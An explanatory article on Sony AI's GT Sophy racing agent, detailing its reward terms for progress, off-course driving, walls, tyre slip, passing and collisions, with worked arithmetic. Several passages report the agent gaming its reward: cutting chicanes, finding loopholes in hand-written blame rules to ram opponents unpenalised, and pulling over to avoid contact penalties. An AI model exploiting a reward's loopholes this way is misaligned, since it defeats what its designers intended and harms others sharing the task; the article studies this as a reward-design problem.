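# Gran Turismo Sophy and Reward Design for Racing Etiquette

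## What GT Sophy is and what fair racing asks of a driver

Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy) is a computer program that drives race cars in Gran Turismo, a series of PlayStation racing games. Sony AI, a research company that Sony set up in April 2020, developed it with Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the games, and Sony Interactive Entertainment, the PlayStation business. Polyphony Digital provided the simulator and Sony Interactive Entertainment the infrastructure for large-scale training (Sony AI, 2022). GT Sophy learned its racing lines and overtaking moves through deep reinforcement learning, rather than from engineers' instructions. In this method, a neural network gets better, by trial and error, at earning a numerical score.

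The name GT Sophy covers more than one program. The research version ran on a separate computer connected to a PlayStation 4 running the 2017 game Gran Turismo Sport. In October 2021, four copies of it beat a team of four of the world's best players. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) described that version in full in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*. People can race against the shipped versions in the next game, Gran Turismo 7. Sony AI (2023) announced the first of these in February 2023.

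Sony AI's *Unveiling Gran Turismo Sophy* (2022) contrasts racing with chess, shogi and Go, which computers had mastered without having to deal with physics. A racing driver works at the limit of the tyres' grip, and other cars constantly change the problem. A car close behind another meets less air resistance and can exceed its normal top speed, but it also loses some of the air pressure that pushes it onto the road, so it needs longer to brake. The rules about collisions also leave a good deal to interpretation. A realistic simulator lets researchers study all of this without wrecking cars. Real driverless racing was much less advanced at the time. Wurman and colleagues note that the Indy Autonomous Challenge, a 2021 contest for full-sized cars, cut its planned head-to-head racing back to time trials and simple obstacle avoidance.

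Sony also had a product in mind. Sony AI wanted an opponent that top players would enjoy racing, which is a different goal from winning. Even a fast program would have been no use to Polyphony Digital if it forced its way past other cars.

Wurman and colleagues divide a racer's job into four skills. Car control means knowing how the vehicle behaves and the quirks of the track. Tactics are the manoeuvres for passing and defending. Etiquette means following sportsmanship rules, which they describe as highly refined but imprecisely specified. Strategy is longer-term thinking, such as modelling an opponent and deciding when to attempt a pass. They claim notable advances for GT Sophy in the first three skills and concede that it lacked strategy. It would pass at the first chance on a straight, even when enough of the straight remained for the other driver to use its slipstream (the pocket of thinner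 air behind a car) to retake the position.

### Contact, blame and the stewards

Racing etiquette can hold a driver responsible for a collision that an opponent's mistake helped cause. For example, two cars approach a hard corner nose to tail, and the leader brakes a fraction of a second earlier than the follower expects. The follower runs into the leader, and even a light bump at that moment can make the leading car lose control. The follower gets the penalty, even if the leader made a small mistake, because drivers expect whoever is behind to allow for early braking. Wurman and colleagues point out that Go and chess have no equivalent, since players are never penalized for an opponent's weak move.

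A sideswipe on a straight is a clearer case. Both drivers have room to hold their lines, so the one who moves across has little excuse. Pushing a car wide in a corner is harder to judge. A driver alone on the track takes a corner by starting at the outer edge, cutting to the inside and moving back out, because the wider arc allows more speed. If a rival is alongside on the outside, moving back out leaves the rival no room. Under racing etiquette, the inside driver should leave room and accept a slower exit. Experienced drivers can disagree about how much room to leave and whether the rival was far enough alongside to deserve it.

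Stewards settle such questions. They are human judges who review incidents during the race and decide which drivers, if any, to penalise. Gran Turismo Sport enforces a penalty by limiting the car to 100 km/h in certain zones until the driver has served the time. At the Circuit de la Sarthe, the Le Mans track and the fastest of the three on which GT Sophy raced, cars exceed 300 km/h. A three-second penalty at that speed loses the driver about two seconds, because the car takes three seconds to cover what it would have covered in one, and braking and getting back up to speed lose more time. Human drivers with good strategic sense will often stay behind a rival who has a penalty to serve and wait for an easy pass, whereas GT Sophy tried to force its way by.

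Stewards don't punish every touch. Cars race inches apart, and Wurman and colleagues describe a small amount of unintentional contact as fairly common and acceptable. Stewards judge contact partly by how it affects the cars in the next few seconds, since the same tap might leave one driver unaffected and put another into a wall. The rules for one event hosted on The SimGrid, a platform for online racing events, define a "racing incident" as a collision in which no single driver was wholly or predominantly to blame. The penalties listed in those rules are a loose guideline, and stewards can impose higher ones.

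Gran Turismo also has an automatic penalty system for online races, and its makers have struggled to draw the same line. Gran Turismo's *Online Penalty Adjustments Notice (20 March)* (2020) announced a change to how the algorithm judged light contact, without giving the old or new criterion. Human and automatic verdicts can also differ. GTPlanet's *New Online Racing Penalties Leave Gran Turismo’s Top Drivers Fuming* describes a Gran Turismo 7 race in which three cars made light contact and all continued. The game issued no contact penalty, but the organisers disqualified one of the drivers 11 days later. Stewards have the final say at live events. For a Gran Turismo Sport cup in 2019, the rules of the FIA, the world governing body of motorsport, made the stewards' panel the only authority on disputes. This settles disputes but doesn't make the verdicts predictable. GTPlanet's *Competitors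 and Viewers Criticize Stewarding at FIA GT Championship’s Nurburgring World Tour* reports that both competitors and viewers complained about the judging.

So a researcher who wants a program to drive fairly has to work from people's judgements, some of them contested, because there is no rulebook to copy.

### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, a learner, called an agent, acts in a series of steps. At each step it receives an observation, which is a list of numbers describing its situation, and chooses an action. A moment later it receives a new observation and a reward, a single number used to score what just happened. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The policy starts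 out close to random, and the agent is not shown examples of good laps.

The agent's target is the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. If r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on, the agent maximises

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. GT Sophy's was 0.9896 and its steps were a tenth of a second long. A reward one second away therefore counted for about 90 per cent of its face value, and one 6.6 seconds away for half.

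The discount factor, γ, sets how much an agent values future rewards, which can decide whether it brakes for a corner. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that a car earns one point for every metre it advances and is approaching a tight bend at 50 metres a second, with ten steps a second. If it doesn't brake, it earns 5 points a step for two seconds, then hits a wall and earns nothing for the next three. If it brakes, it earns 3.5 points a step for those two seconds and 2.5 a step for three seconds through the bend. Without a discount, braking wins by 145 points to 100. At GT Sophy's discount factor, it still wins, by about 116 to 91. But if γ is 0.9, braking is worth about 34 points and crashing about 44, because the points lost after the crash are too far ahead to count for much. An agent trained to maximise that score would drive into the wall.

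The reward function is the list of things that earn or lose the agent points, together with the formula that combines them. The designers' choice of reward function largely determines what the agent learns to do well or badly. Lap time alone is a hard reward for a racing agent to learn from because it arrives only once a lap, after hundreds of actions, and gives almost no clue which of them helped.

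### Two earlier agents in Gran Turismo Sport

A group from Sony and the University of Zurich had already run into both problems. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020) replaced lap time with progress along the track's centre line, which they could measure at every step. With progress as the only reward, their agents did not brake for sharp curves and scraped along the walls instead. A car scraping a wall still makes progress, and the discount factors of 0.98 and 0.982 halved the weight of a reward in under four seconds, so the later benefit of braking early counted for too little. The group then added a fixed penalty for touching a wall. The agents ignored a small penalty, and with a large one they braked to a standstill to avoid touching the wall at all. A penalty that grew with the square of the car's speed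 worked.

The resulting agents beat the fastest recorded human laps in all three combinations of car and track that the team tried, by 0.15, 0.04 and 0.62 seconds. Two of the comparisons included more than 52,000 players each, and the third about 28,000. Training took less than 73 hours on four PlayStations and one desktop computer. But each agent drove only one car on one track, with no other cars present. Fuchs and colleagues proposed that future work let the agent perceive other cars and change the reward to discourage unfair driving.

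In *Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to drive fast alone, then added another car and a reward for gaining on it and pulling away, and finally increased the penalty for collisions. They tested the agent behind five cars driven by the game's slower built-in AI, and it passed all five. When the team compared the agent's fastest run with an expert human's, the agent got past the field sooner but hit cars and walls more. The comparison is rough because the expert had only two attempts, against ten for each agent. A more important limitation is that the team measured the total time a car spent in contact with others, which doesn't distinguish between the agent hitting another car and being hit.

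### What GT Sophy receives and what it controls

The GT Sophy team kept the rewards for progress and passing and took on much stronger opponents. Their agent requested an observation from the game and chose an action ten times a second. The game updates 60 times a second, but the team tested action rates from 5 to 60 a second and found no substantial gain above 10.

GT Sophy receives the road ahead as points rather than a camera image. Three rows of 60 three-dimensional points, measured relative to the car, mark the left edge, right edge and centre line of the track. The points spread out as the car speeds up, so they always span roughly the next six seconds of travel, or about 170 metres at 100 km/h and 500 metres at 300 km/h. The agent also receives the car's velocity, acceleration and rate of rotation, the load and slip angle of each tyre, and signals for leaving the course, touching a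 barrier and running in another car's slipstream.

The agent receives information on nearby cars in two lists, one for those in front and one for those behind, each ordered from nearest to farthest up to a fixed limit. For every car, it gets the position of the centre of mass, the velocity and the acceleration, all relative to its own. This describes a rival as a moving point, with no length or width. When two cars are side by side, the distance between their points is only a few centimetres greater if they are almost touching than if they are touching, so the agent has to learn from experience how close is too close.

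The policy outputs two numbers between −1 and 1. One controls steering. The other controls the throttle when positive and the brake when negative, a reasonable simplification because drivers rarely use both pedals at once. Human players can also change gear and adjust the traction control and brake balance, but the agent's connection to the game did not allow this.

Whether this made for an even contest is a matter of opinion, and Wurman and colleagues claim only that it was fair enough. The agent had exact positions, which a human has to judge by eye, and it perceived cars behind it as clearly as those in front. Humans could see the kerbs and the surface beyond the track edge, which GT Sophy could detect only by driving on them. The most obvious difference was reaction time, 23 to 30 milliseconds for the agent against the 200 to 250 that people often quote for professional athletes. The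 team retrained the agent with artificial delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, and all of the delayed agents still set superhuman lap times. The test covered only solo laps on one track, Lago Maggiore, and quick reactions probably matter more when the car in front does something unexpected.

The input most relevant to etiquette is also the crudest, a flag that switches on when GT Sophy's car touches another. The flag is the same whether GT Sophy runs into a braking rival or a rival rams it from behind, and it doesn't show whether a steward would penalise anyone. Any estimate of blame had to come from the reward function, which the engineers wrote by hand and which could use only the cars' recorded movements.

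## Rewards for driving fast, staying on track and overtaking

Wurman and colleagues built GT Sophy's reward function from eight components. Three of them penalise contact with other cars. The remaining five cover progress round the track, leaving the course, touching walls, sliding, and gaining or losing ground on rivals. After each step of a tenth of a second, the training program compares the state of the game before and after the step, calculates every component, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results:

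R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w₈R₈

The engineers tuned the weights by hand, with a separate set for each track. The weights also put the components on a common scale, since some are measured in metres and others involve the square of a speed.

### Progress along the track

Course progress is the main source of points, and the idea came from Fuchs and colleagues' earlier agents. The program finds the point on the track's centre line closest to the car and measures how far along the line it lies from the start. If this distance was l metres before the step and is l′ after it, then

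R(progress) = l′ − l

Before weighting, the car earns one point for every metre it advances.

A more direct way to reward a fast lap would be to give the agent a fixed penalty for every step until it finishes, so that the quickest lap has the smallest total penalty. The team tried this, but the agent never learned to complete the track, according to the paper's first draft as quoted in a referee's report in the accompanying *Peer Review File*. A beginner that can't finish a lap gets the same penalty per step whether it drives well or badly, so it can't learn from its score which driving is better. With rewards for progress, GT Sophy could get round the track after a few hours of training.

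Progress per step is a fair measure of driving only if every step lasts the same amount of time. The agent received its observations over a network, and an observation that arrived a tenth of a second late would have shown twice the progress for the same driving. The team discarded the steps in which it detected such delays.

Measuring progress along the centre line also affects the route the agent takes. *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a car makes the most centre-line progress by keeping to the inside of a bend. For example, a quarter-circle bend with a radius of 50 metres at the centre line is about 79 metres long. A car five metres inside that line drives only 71 metres but is rewarded for all 79. This is reasonable when the car can hold its speed, because the shorter path saves time. However, the incentive to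 move inward continues past the edge of the track.

### Cutting corners

Without a penalty for leaving the course, an agent will drive across the grass. Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022) describes a version of GT Sophy trained this way at Sarthe. It lapped faster, but in a race the game would have given it 28 seconds of penalties. GT Sophy's normal lap there took about 193 seconds.

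The team's first fix was to give no progress reward while the car was off course. The agent relied on the game's rule, which counts a car as off course when three or more tyres are out of bounds. The painted edges would have been a poor guide because the game often treats kerbs and some of the tarmac beyond them as part of the course.

This reduces the incentive to cut corners but doesn't remove it. A chicane is a quick pair of bends in opposite directions that forces cars to slow down. Suppose one has a centre line 120 metres long, and a car needs four seconds to drive it properly but only 1.5 seconds to go straight across the grass. Driving properly earns 120 points. Cutting across earns nothing for 1.5 seconds, but if the car then drives at 60 metres a second for the remaining 2.5, it earns 150 points because it reached the fast part of the track sooner.

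The off-course penalty is there to make up the difference. Let t be the total time the car has spent off course before the step, t′ the total after it, and v the car's speed in km/h at the end of the step. At Dragon Trail Seaside and Lago Maggiore, the two slower tracks, the penalty was

R(off course) = −(t′ − t) × v²

and at Sarthe it was

R(off course) = −(t′ − t) × v

The off-course penalty has to depend on speed, because under a flat penalty per second the agent could reduce its total by crossing the grass faster. The linear form multiplies time off course by speed, which gives distance, so the penalty is a fixed 3.6 points per metre before weighting. With the squared form, the penalty per metre rises with speed, from 360 points at 100 km/h to 1,080 at 300 km/h.

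Wurman and colleagues used the linear form of the penalty at Sarthe because the squared form would have produced extremely large values. Cars were much faster there than on the other two tracks, and the corners were particularly easy to cut. Very large penalties also made network training unstable, so the team capped the size of the updates.

Sarthe's first and final chicanes were still a problem, so the team doubled the penalty in both. This didn't fully solve the problem, and in the October 2021 race GT Sophy and the human drivers all received small penalties for exceeding track limits, particularly in the final chicane.

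To measure the effect of the off-course penalty, the team trained agents without it for solo laps at Maggiore. Agents with the full reward averaged 114.47 seconds and stayed within the track limits on 98 per cent of laps. Without the penalty, they averaged 115.07 seconds and stayed within the limits on 90 per cent. The 0.6-second difference is large for this track, where Valerio Gallo, one of the world's best players, had a best lap of 114.466 seconds in the team's July 2021 time trial.

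The agents got slower at Maggiore when they were free to cut corners, which is odd, and Wurman and colleagues don't explain it. Maggiore may have few shortcuts worth taking, in which case running wide would mostly slow the car, and the penalty would help the agent find the edge of the usable road. At Sarthe, cutting corners made the agent faster. The Maggiore averages come from only five training runs per version. A referee asked for 8 to 16, and the team replied that each run tied up its equipment for more than ten days.

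Later agents have kept both fixes in some form. The agent in *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver* (2024) earns progress only on the racing surface and receives a penalty at the track edges that grows with the square of its speed. The agent in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024), which drives from camera images, uses a penalty that grows linearly with speed. A later GT Sophy reward, described in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), is stricter because it counts the longest time that any one tyre spent off course, instead of requiring three tyres to be off.

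### Walls and sliding tyres

The wall penalty has the same form as the squared off-course penalty, with time in contact with a wall in place of time off course:

R(wall) = −(time in contact during the step) × v²

A tenth of a second against a wall at 180 km/h incurs a penalty of 3,240 points before weighting, and the same contact at 60 km/h incurs 360. Unlike Fuchs and colleagues' wall penalty, this one also increases with how long the contact lasts within the step.

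The wall penalty is mainly meant to stop the agent from using walls to turn, rather than to prevent damage. Hitting a wall can change the car's direction faster than the tyres can. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent* gives this reason for its own wall penalty, which is proportional to speed rather than to speed squared.

The tyre-slip penalty was a learning aid. It uses two measurements for each tyre. The slip ratio compares how fast the tyre is turning with how fast it is moving over the road, so it is large when a wheel spins or locks. The slip angle is the angle between the direction in which the tyre points and the direction in which it is actually travelling. The penalty is

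R(slip) = −(sum over the four tyres of |slip ratio| × |slip angle|)

with the slip ratio capped at 1. Because the formula multiplies the two, a wheel that spins while the car goes perfectly straight costs nothing, and neither does a freely rolling tyre that slides a little sideways. The agent pays when both happen together, as when a car skids under power or braking. Sony AI says that the progress, wall and off-course terms should be enough to learn from, and that the team added the slip term to speed learning up.

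The tyre-slip penalty may discourage useful slip, since a tyre needs some slip to produce grip and fast drivers use a good deal of it. The test-driver agent avoids this because it is penalised only for slip beyond the angle at which its tyres produce the most cornering force. Wurman and colleagues left the tyre-slip term out at Sarthe. The later GT Sophy reward in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* also omits it, and instead penalises abrupt steering and repeated changes of steering direction.

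An agent needs only these four terms to drive alone. To test whether they worked beyond the three tracks it had been tuning for, Sony AI trained an agent on the Nürburgring Nordschleife, a 20.8-kilometre track with more than 150 corners. The agent lapped in 5:22.975. The best time by a player was 5:26.682, and Lewis Hamilton, the seven-time Formula 1 champion, had set 5:40.622 for a challenge in the game.

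### A reason to overtake

Wurman and colleagues found that a reward for progress alone did not push GT Sophy to overtake. If the car in front was fast enough, GT Sophy would learn to follow it and collect the reward without risking a crash.

A rough calculation shows why an agent that is still learning to overtake has little reason to keep practising. Say GT Sophy is 10 metres behind a rival and both are travelling at 50 metres a second. Following earns 5 points a step, and an endless run of such steps is worth about 481 points at GT Sophy's discount factor. If the rival is just as fast, overtaking and settling 10 metres in front of it gains 20 metres once, for at most 20 extra points. A crash that stops the car for three seconds loses about 129 points. Trying to pass is worthwhile only when the chance of such a crash is below about 13 per cent, before counting any penalty for the collision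 itself. An agent that is still learning will crash much more often than that.

The passing bonus, which Song and colleagues had used in an earlier form, makes gaining on a rival worth points in itself. Let d be the distance along the centre line from GT Sophy to the rival before the step, and d′ the distance after it. Both are positive if the rival is ahead and negative if it is behind. Then

R(passing) = sum over nearby rivals of (d − d′)

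A rival counts as nearby if it is no more than 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind. GT Sophy earns a point for each metre it gains on a nearby rival and loses a point for each metre it gives up. In the example above, a successful pass earns up to 40 points instead of 20, but a crash loses about 34 more points as the rival drives out of range. If the bonus counts in full, the acceptable risk of a crash rises from about 13 per cent to about 20 per cent.

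The progress reward doesn't depend on the speed of the car behind, but the passing bonus lets GT Sophy avoid a loss by holding that car up. Wurman and colleagues intended this, and say that the negative half of the bonus encouraged defensive driving.

The negative half of the bonus also stops the agent from gaining points by passing the same car repeatedly. If the agent earned 20 points for every overtake and lost nothing when a rival overtook it, it could pass a car, drop back and pass again for the whole race. With the symmetric bonus, it earns 20 points by going from 10 metres behind to 10 metres ahead and loses 20 by going back, so the round trip adds up to zero.

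Discounting complicates this slightly, because a loss ten seconds away counts for only 35 per cent as much as an immediate one. An agent that swapped places with a rival every ten seconds would therefore score about 15 points. But it would score 20 by passing once and staying ahead, so it has no reason to give the place back.

The edge of the 40-metre range could have produced a similar loophole. If the program had checked only where the rival was at the end of a step, GT Sophy could have dropped from 39 metres behind to 41 without losing points, because the rival would have been out of range. Closing back to 39 would then have earned 2 points, and the agent could have repeated this. Wurman and colleagues' formula counts a step if the rival was in range at its start or end, so the 2 points lost and the 2 points gained cancel out.

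The team switched off the passing bonus at Sarthe's first and final chicanes, where a driver can gain many metres on nearby cars by cutting the corner. Elsewhere, the bonus still rewards ground gained off course. The formula suggests that a driver can lose ground inside one of these chicanes without losing any passing reward, then earn some by regaining that ground on the next straight, a side effect Wurman and colleagues don't discuss.

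Even with the bonus off and the off-course penalty doubled, GT Sophy sometimes got a penalty for trying to overtake in the final chicane when it could have passed later in the race. In their reply to the referees, the researchers called these attempts clearly ill-advised and said they had tried hard to discourage them. GT Sophy probably still made them because a car that gets ahead in the chicane has a clearer road afterwards, where it earns the progress reward as usual.

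### One step worked by hand

For example, a car travelling at 180 km/h (50 metres a second) advances 5 metres in one step and earns 5 points for progress. In the same step, it closes the gap to the car in front from 10 metres to 9, which earns a passing bonus of 1 point. If no other cars are in range and the car doesn't slide or touch anything, its total reward before weighting is 6 points.

If the car spends that whole tenth of a second off course, it earns no progress reward. The squared penalty is 0.1 × 180² = 3,240 points, and the linear one is 0.1 × 180 = 18 points, or 36 where the team doubled it.

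| Before weighting | On course | Off course, Seaside or Maggiore | Off course, Sarthe | Off course, Sarthe's first or final chicane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course progress | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Off-course penalty | 0 | −3,240 | −18 | −36 |
| Passing bonus | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The squared penalty is 180 times the linear one here, but the engineers could give it a much smaller weight, so the ratio doesn't show how much more strongly the agent was discouraged from leaving the track at Maggiore than at Sarthe. It is more useful to compare speeds on the same track. At 90 km/h, the squared penalty for a tenth of a second off course would be a quarter as large, and the linear one half as large.

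### What the passing bonus changed

The researchers tested the bonus in races between two teams of four cars, where the opponents were copies of a slightly less competitive GT Sophy. First place earned 10 points, followed by 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) notes that a team score of 19.5 is a tie, since the points total 39.

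Agents trained with the full reward scored 19.73 on average, and agents trained without the passing bonus scored 14.88. A team gets 20 points for finishing first, fourth, sixth and seventh, 15 for finishing third, fourth, sixth and eighth, and the minimum of 10 for taking the last four places. Removing various practice scenarios and opponents from the training never lowered the score as much as removing the bonus did.

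The bonus reaches only 40 metres ahead, although the agent could see cars up to 60 metres ahead, or 75 at Sarthe. In the July 2021 races, GT Sophy drove more slowly than it should have when a rival was 40 to 80 metres in front. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) attributes this to the agent's lack of training in that situation and its reliance on an input that showed only whether any car was within 75 metres ahead, rather than to the difference between the two ranges. The team removed that input and added practice at catching up.

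J. Christian Gerdes, a referee who works on full-sized automated race cars, made a more serious criticism. In the July race at Seaside, he saw three GT Sophy cars fall behind the field while running close together, and suspected that they were slowing each other down with badly timed attempts to pass. An experienced driver would follow the car ahead until both had caught up with the pack. Gerdes thought the cars mistimed their passes because the reward measured passing over too short a time.

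The discount factor supports his point. Suppose GT Sophy can pass now, but the rival will use the slipstream to retake the place ten seconds later. The pass earns 20 points and the later loss subtracts about 7, for a net gain of 13. If GT Sophy instead waits ten seconds and then passes for good, the discounted bonus is only 7 points. On the bonus alone, passing immediately is the better choice, which fits GT Sophy's habit of overtaking at the first opportunity on a straight.

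The researchers said that some of the odd overtaking attempts may not have been mistakes. Tyre wear and fuel consumption were switched off, so an unlikely pass might occasionally work and do no harm if it failed. They also said that the October version had trained against better opponents and might have learned to recognise hopeless attempts.

A further weakness of the passing bonus, and a more important one for etiquette, is that it measures only the distance between two cars. GT Sophy therefore earns the same points for gaining a metre by braking later as for gaining it by knocking the rival off its line.

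## Penalties for hitting other cars

The passing bonus doesn't distinguish skill from force, so the reward function also needs a penalty for contact. The formula has to set that penalty using only a tenth of a second of the race, without knowing who was to blame or whether the other car will spin. In Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), the researcher Alisa Devlic says the team had no precisely defined rules and no dataset to learn from.

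### Too timid, then too aggressive

The team first gave the agent a fixed penalty whenever it touched another car. Sony AI reports that these agents were sometimes too cautious when they raced some of the best drivers at Polyphony Digital. They braked while a rival was overtaking, for example, or followed too far behind. A human opponent who noticed this could have exploited it by driving at GT Sophy until it gave way.

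The fixed penalty encourages caution because GT Sophy receives it even when the other driver caused the contact, so the surest way to avoid the penalty is to stay away from other cars. To show the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. When it raced against people or the built-in AI, the agent pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the others to pass and then drove round alone.

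With such a reward function, an agent can score highest by pulling over. GT Sophy can expect about 481 points from driving at 50 metres a second indefinitely, and it loses about 312 of them if it stops for ten seconds first. If we ignore the passing bonus, stopping is better when the agent expects to lose more than 312 points to collisions in traffic, because the other cars will be gone when it starts again.

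The team's next idea was to penalize GT Sophy only for collisions it caused. They considered training a classifier on labelled collisions to decide which car was to blame, but they didn't have enough examples. Instead, they wrote rules by hand, based on the data they had and on conversations with stewards.

The agents found ways to hit opponents without being penalised under every version of these rules. Sony AI doesn't describe these loopholes, but one could arise if a rule always penalised the car behind. An agent in front could then swerve into the path of a faster rival and cause a collision without being penalised. It would also keep its position, so it wouldn't lose points under the passing bonus. A steward would penalise the agent for swerving.

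Just over a week before the July 2021 races, Polyphony Digital's drivers tested the latest agents, which crashed into opponents to push them out of the way and blocked too aggressively. The drivers said the organisers would throw these agents out of the event. Wurman and colleagues report more generally that as they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive.

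A better model of blame would produce worse racing etiquette, likely because the agent changes which collisions happen. A rule might agree with stewards on 95 per cent of the collisions in ordinary races, but an agent that trains against the rule for days will seek out the other 5 per cent, because they carry no penalty.

In the week that remained, the team went back to penalizing any contact, this time lightly, and added larger penalties for the collisions stewards were most likely to punish. Peter Wurman, who led the project, said on the Gran Turismo website that everyone had underestimated how hard it would be to get sportsmanship right without making the agent too aggressive or too timid.

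### The three formulas

The any-collision penalty is

R(any collision) = −1 if GT Sophy is in contact with at least one other car, and 0 otherwise

The penalty for touching two cars at once is no larger than for touching one. The program calculates the penalty at every step, so GT Sophy is penalized five times if the game registers contact continuously for half a second. Leaning on a rival through a corner therefore brings a larger total penalty than brushing against it.

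The rear-end penalty applies when GT Sophy touches a car that is ahead of it:

R(rear-end) = −sum over touched cars ahead of |v − vᵢ|²

v is GT Sophy's velocity and vᵢ is the other car's. Velocity includes direction, so |v − vᵢ| reflects differences in both the speed and direction of the two cars. In a straight rear-end collision, it equals the closing speed.

If GT Sophy is travelling at 50 metres a second and hits a car travelling at 45, the difference is 5 and the penalty is 25 points before weighting. If the other car is travelling at 40, the difference is 10 and the penalty is 100. The penalty grows with the square of the closing speed, as does the energy absorbed in a crash, so it roughly tracks how violent the impact is.

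The rear-end penalty depends on the cars' positions, not on who caused the collision. GT Sophy receives the penalty even if the car ahead brakes unexpectedly early, and racing etiquette also holds the driver behind responsible in that case. However, "ahead" only means that the other car's centre is farther along the track's centre line, so GT Sophy also receives the penalty if a rival running alongside, half a metre in front, swerves into it.

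The penalty for a side-on hit is usually small because two cars running side by side have similar velocities. If one car moves sideways into the other at 2 metres a second, the penalty is only 4 points, even though a sideswipe at racing speed can send a car off the track. The formula also uses the velocities at the end of the step. By then the impact may have made them more similar, so the penalty can understate a short, hard hit.

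The unsporting-collision penalty, used only at Sarthe, is another fixed cost:

R(unsporting) = −1 if at least one contact counts as unsporting, and 0 otherwise

On a straight, contact counts as unsporting if GT Sophy ran into the back of an opponent or sideswiped one. In a curve, where blame is hardest to judge, all contact counts unless an opponent ran into the back of GT Sophy, the clearest case of the opponent being at fault.

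| Type of contact | Any-collision | Rear-end | Unsporting (Sarthe only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy hits the back of a rival, on a straight or in a curve | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GT Sophy sideswipes a rival on a straight | Yes | Only if the rival is ahead | Yes |
| A rival sideswipes GT Sophy on a straight | Yes | Only if the rival is ahead | No |
| The cars touch side to side in a curve, whoever moved | Yes | Only if the rival is ahead | Yes |
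| A rival hits the back of GT Sophy, on a straight or in a curve | Yes | No | No |

The published definition of the unsporting-collision penalty doesn't explain how the program decides which car sideswiped the other. A plausible rule would compare the cars' sideways movement, but it could pick the wrong car when both drift towards each other.

### How GT Sophy stayed confident near other cars

The final reward function brought back the any-collision penalty, which had made the early agents timid. Sony AI says this didn't happen again because the team had chosen better opponents for training and GT Sophy had become better at driving near other cars. An agent that can drive alongside a rival without touching it has less reason to keep its distance.

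Part of the improvement came from changing how the agent sensed its rivals. The team first tried up to two dozen virtual rays extending from the car, each measuring the distance to the first car in its path. The rays could miss a rival that was between two of them or behind another car. They also didn't measure speed directly, so the agent couldn't easily detect whether a rival was braking.

The team then divided the area around the car into a grid, and each cell held the details of the car inside it. If two cars were in the same cell, the agent received details of only the nearer one. When a rival crossed into another cell, the network's inputs changed abruptly, so a tiny change in position could cause a large change in behaviour. The final version used two sorted lists, which largely avoided both problems.

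Sony AI also published an interactive plot based on a moment in the October 2021 event when GT Sophy was side by side with a rival on a straight. The plot shows the total future reward that GT Sophy's network predicts for each combination of steering and throttle. When a reader drags GT Sophy closer to the rival, the network still predicts the highest reward for driving straight on, and a much lower one for steering into the rival. At least in this one example, chosen by the team, GT Sophy had learned to avoid causing a collision without moving away from a car beside it.

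Wurman and colleagues found it especially hard to train the agent to avoid collisions at Sarthe, because the cars were so fast and the track was technically difficult. Simply raising the any-collision penalty made the agent very timid.

Penalizing GT Sophy for every contact, regardless of fault, can discourage it from passing. In an example with invented numbers, a successful pass earns 40 points and one attempt in ten leads to contact. In six out of ten of these contacts, the rival runs into the back of GT Sophy after being passed, and in the other four GT Sophy hits the rival. If the penalty for any contact is 100 points, the average penalty per attempt is 10 points, so passing is worthwhile. The engineers could raise the penalty to 500 to discourage GT Sophy's own mistakes more strongly, but the average penalty would then be 50 points and GT Sophy would be better off staying behind.

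The engineers could instead keep the any-collision penalty at 100 and add an unsporting-collision penalty of 400. GT Sophy would still lose 500 points when it hits a rival, but only 100 when a rival hits it from behind. The average penalty per overtaking attempt would then be 10 + 0.04 × 400 = 26 points, so overtaking would still be worthwhile.

### What a collision costs in metres

The formulas show how the penalties vary, but the weights determine whether a collision is worth avoiding. Wurman and colleagues published the weights for the three tracks only as an image of a table. A penalty's equivalent in metres of progress can still be written in symbols.

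Let w(progress), w(any), w(rear) and w(unsporting) be the sizes of the four weights, and let d be the difference in velocity between the two cars. If GT Sophy hits the back of a car at Sarthe and the contact lasts one step, it forgoes

(w(any) + w(rear) × d² + w(unsporting)) / w(progress) metres

At Seaside and Maggiore, w(unsporting) does not apply. If a rival hits GT Sophy from behind, only w(any) applies. Each metre of progress earns w(progress) points, so dividing a collision penalty by w(progress) converts it into metres. Doubling w(progress) would halve every collision penalty measured this way, even if the engineers left the collision weights unchanged.

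Sony researchers have published actual numbers for a later agent. Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, trained an agent to race in Gran Turismo 7 from camera images. They used weights of 1 for progress, 6 for any contact, 0.5 for the squared difference in speed and 3 for gaining on rivals. Their weights followed earlier work, but their reward function isn't the one from 2021, so these numbers can only illustrate the scale. If speeds are in metres a second, a contact lasting one step costs:

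| Difference in speed | Fixed penalty | Speed penalty | Total, in metres of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 m/s (7 km/h) | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 6 | 12.5 | 18.5 |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 6 | 50 | 56 |

At 50 metres a second, the penalty for a light touch is equivalent to losing about an eighth of a second, and the penalty for a hit at a speed difference of 10 metres a second is equivalent to losing just over one second. A car travelling at 300 km/h loses about 167 metres from a steward's three-second penalty, even ignoring braking and acceleration. A fixed penalty of 6 metres is roughly the average distance lost per light touch if stewards give that three-second penalty for one touch in 28.

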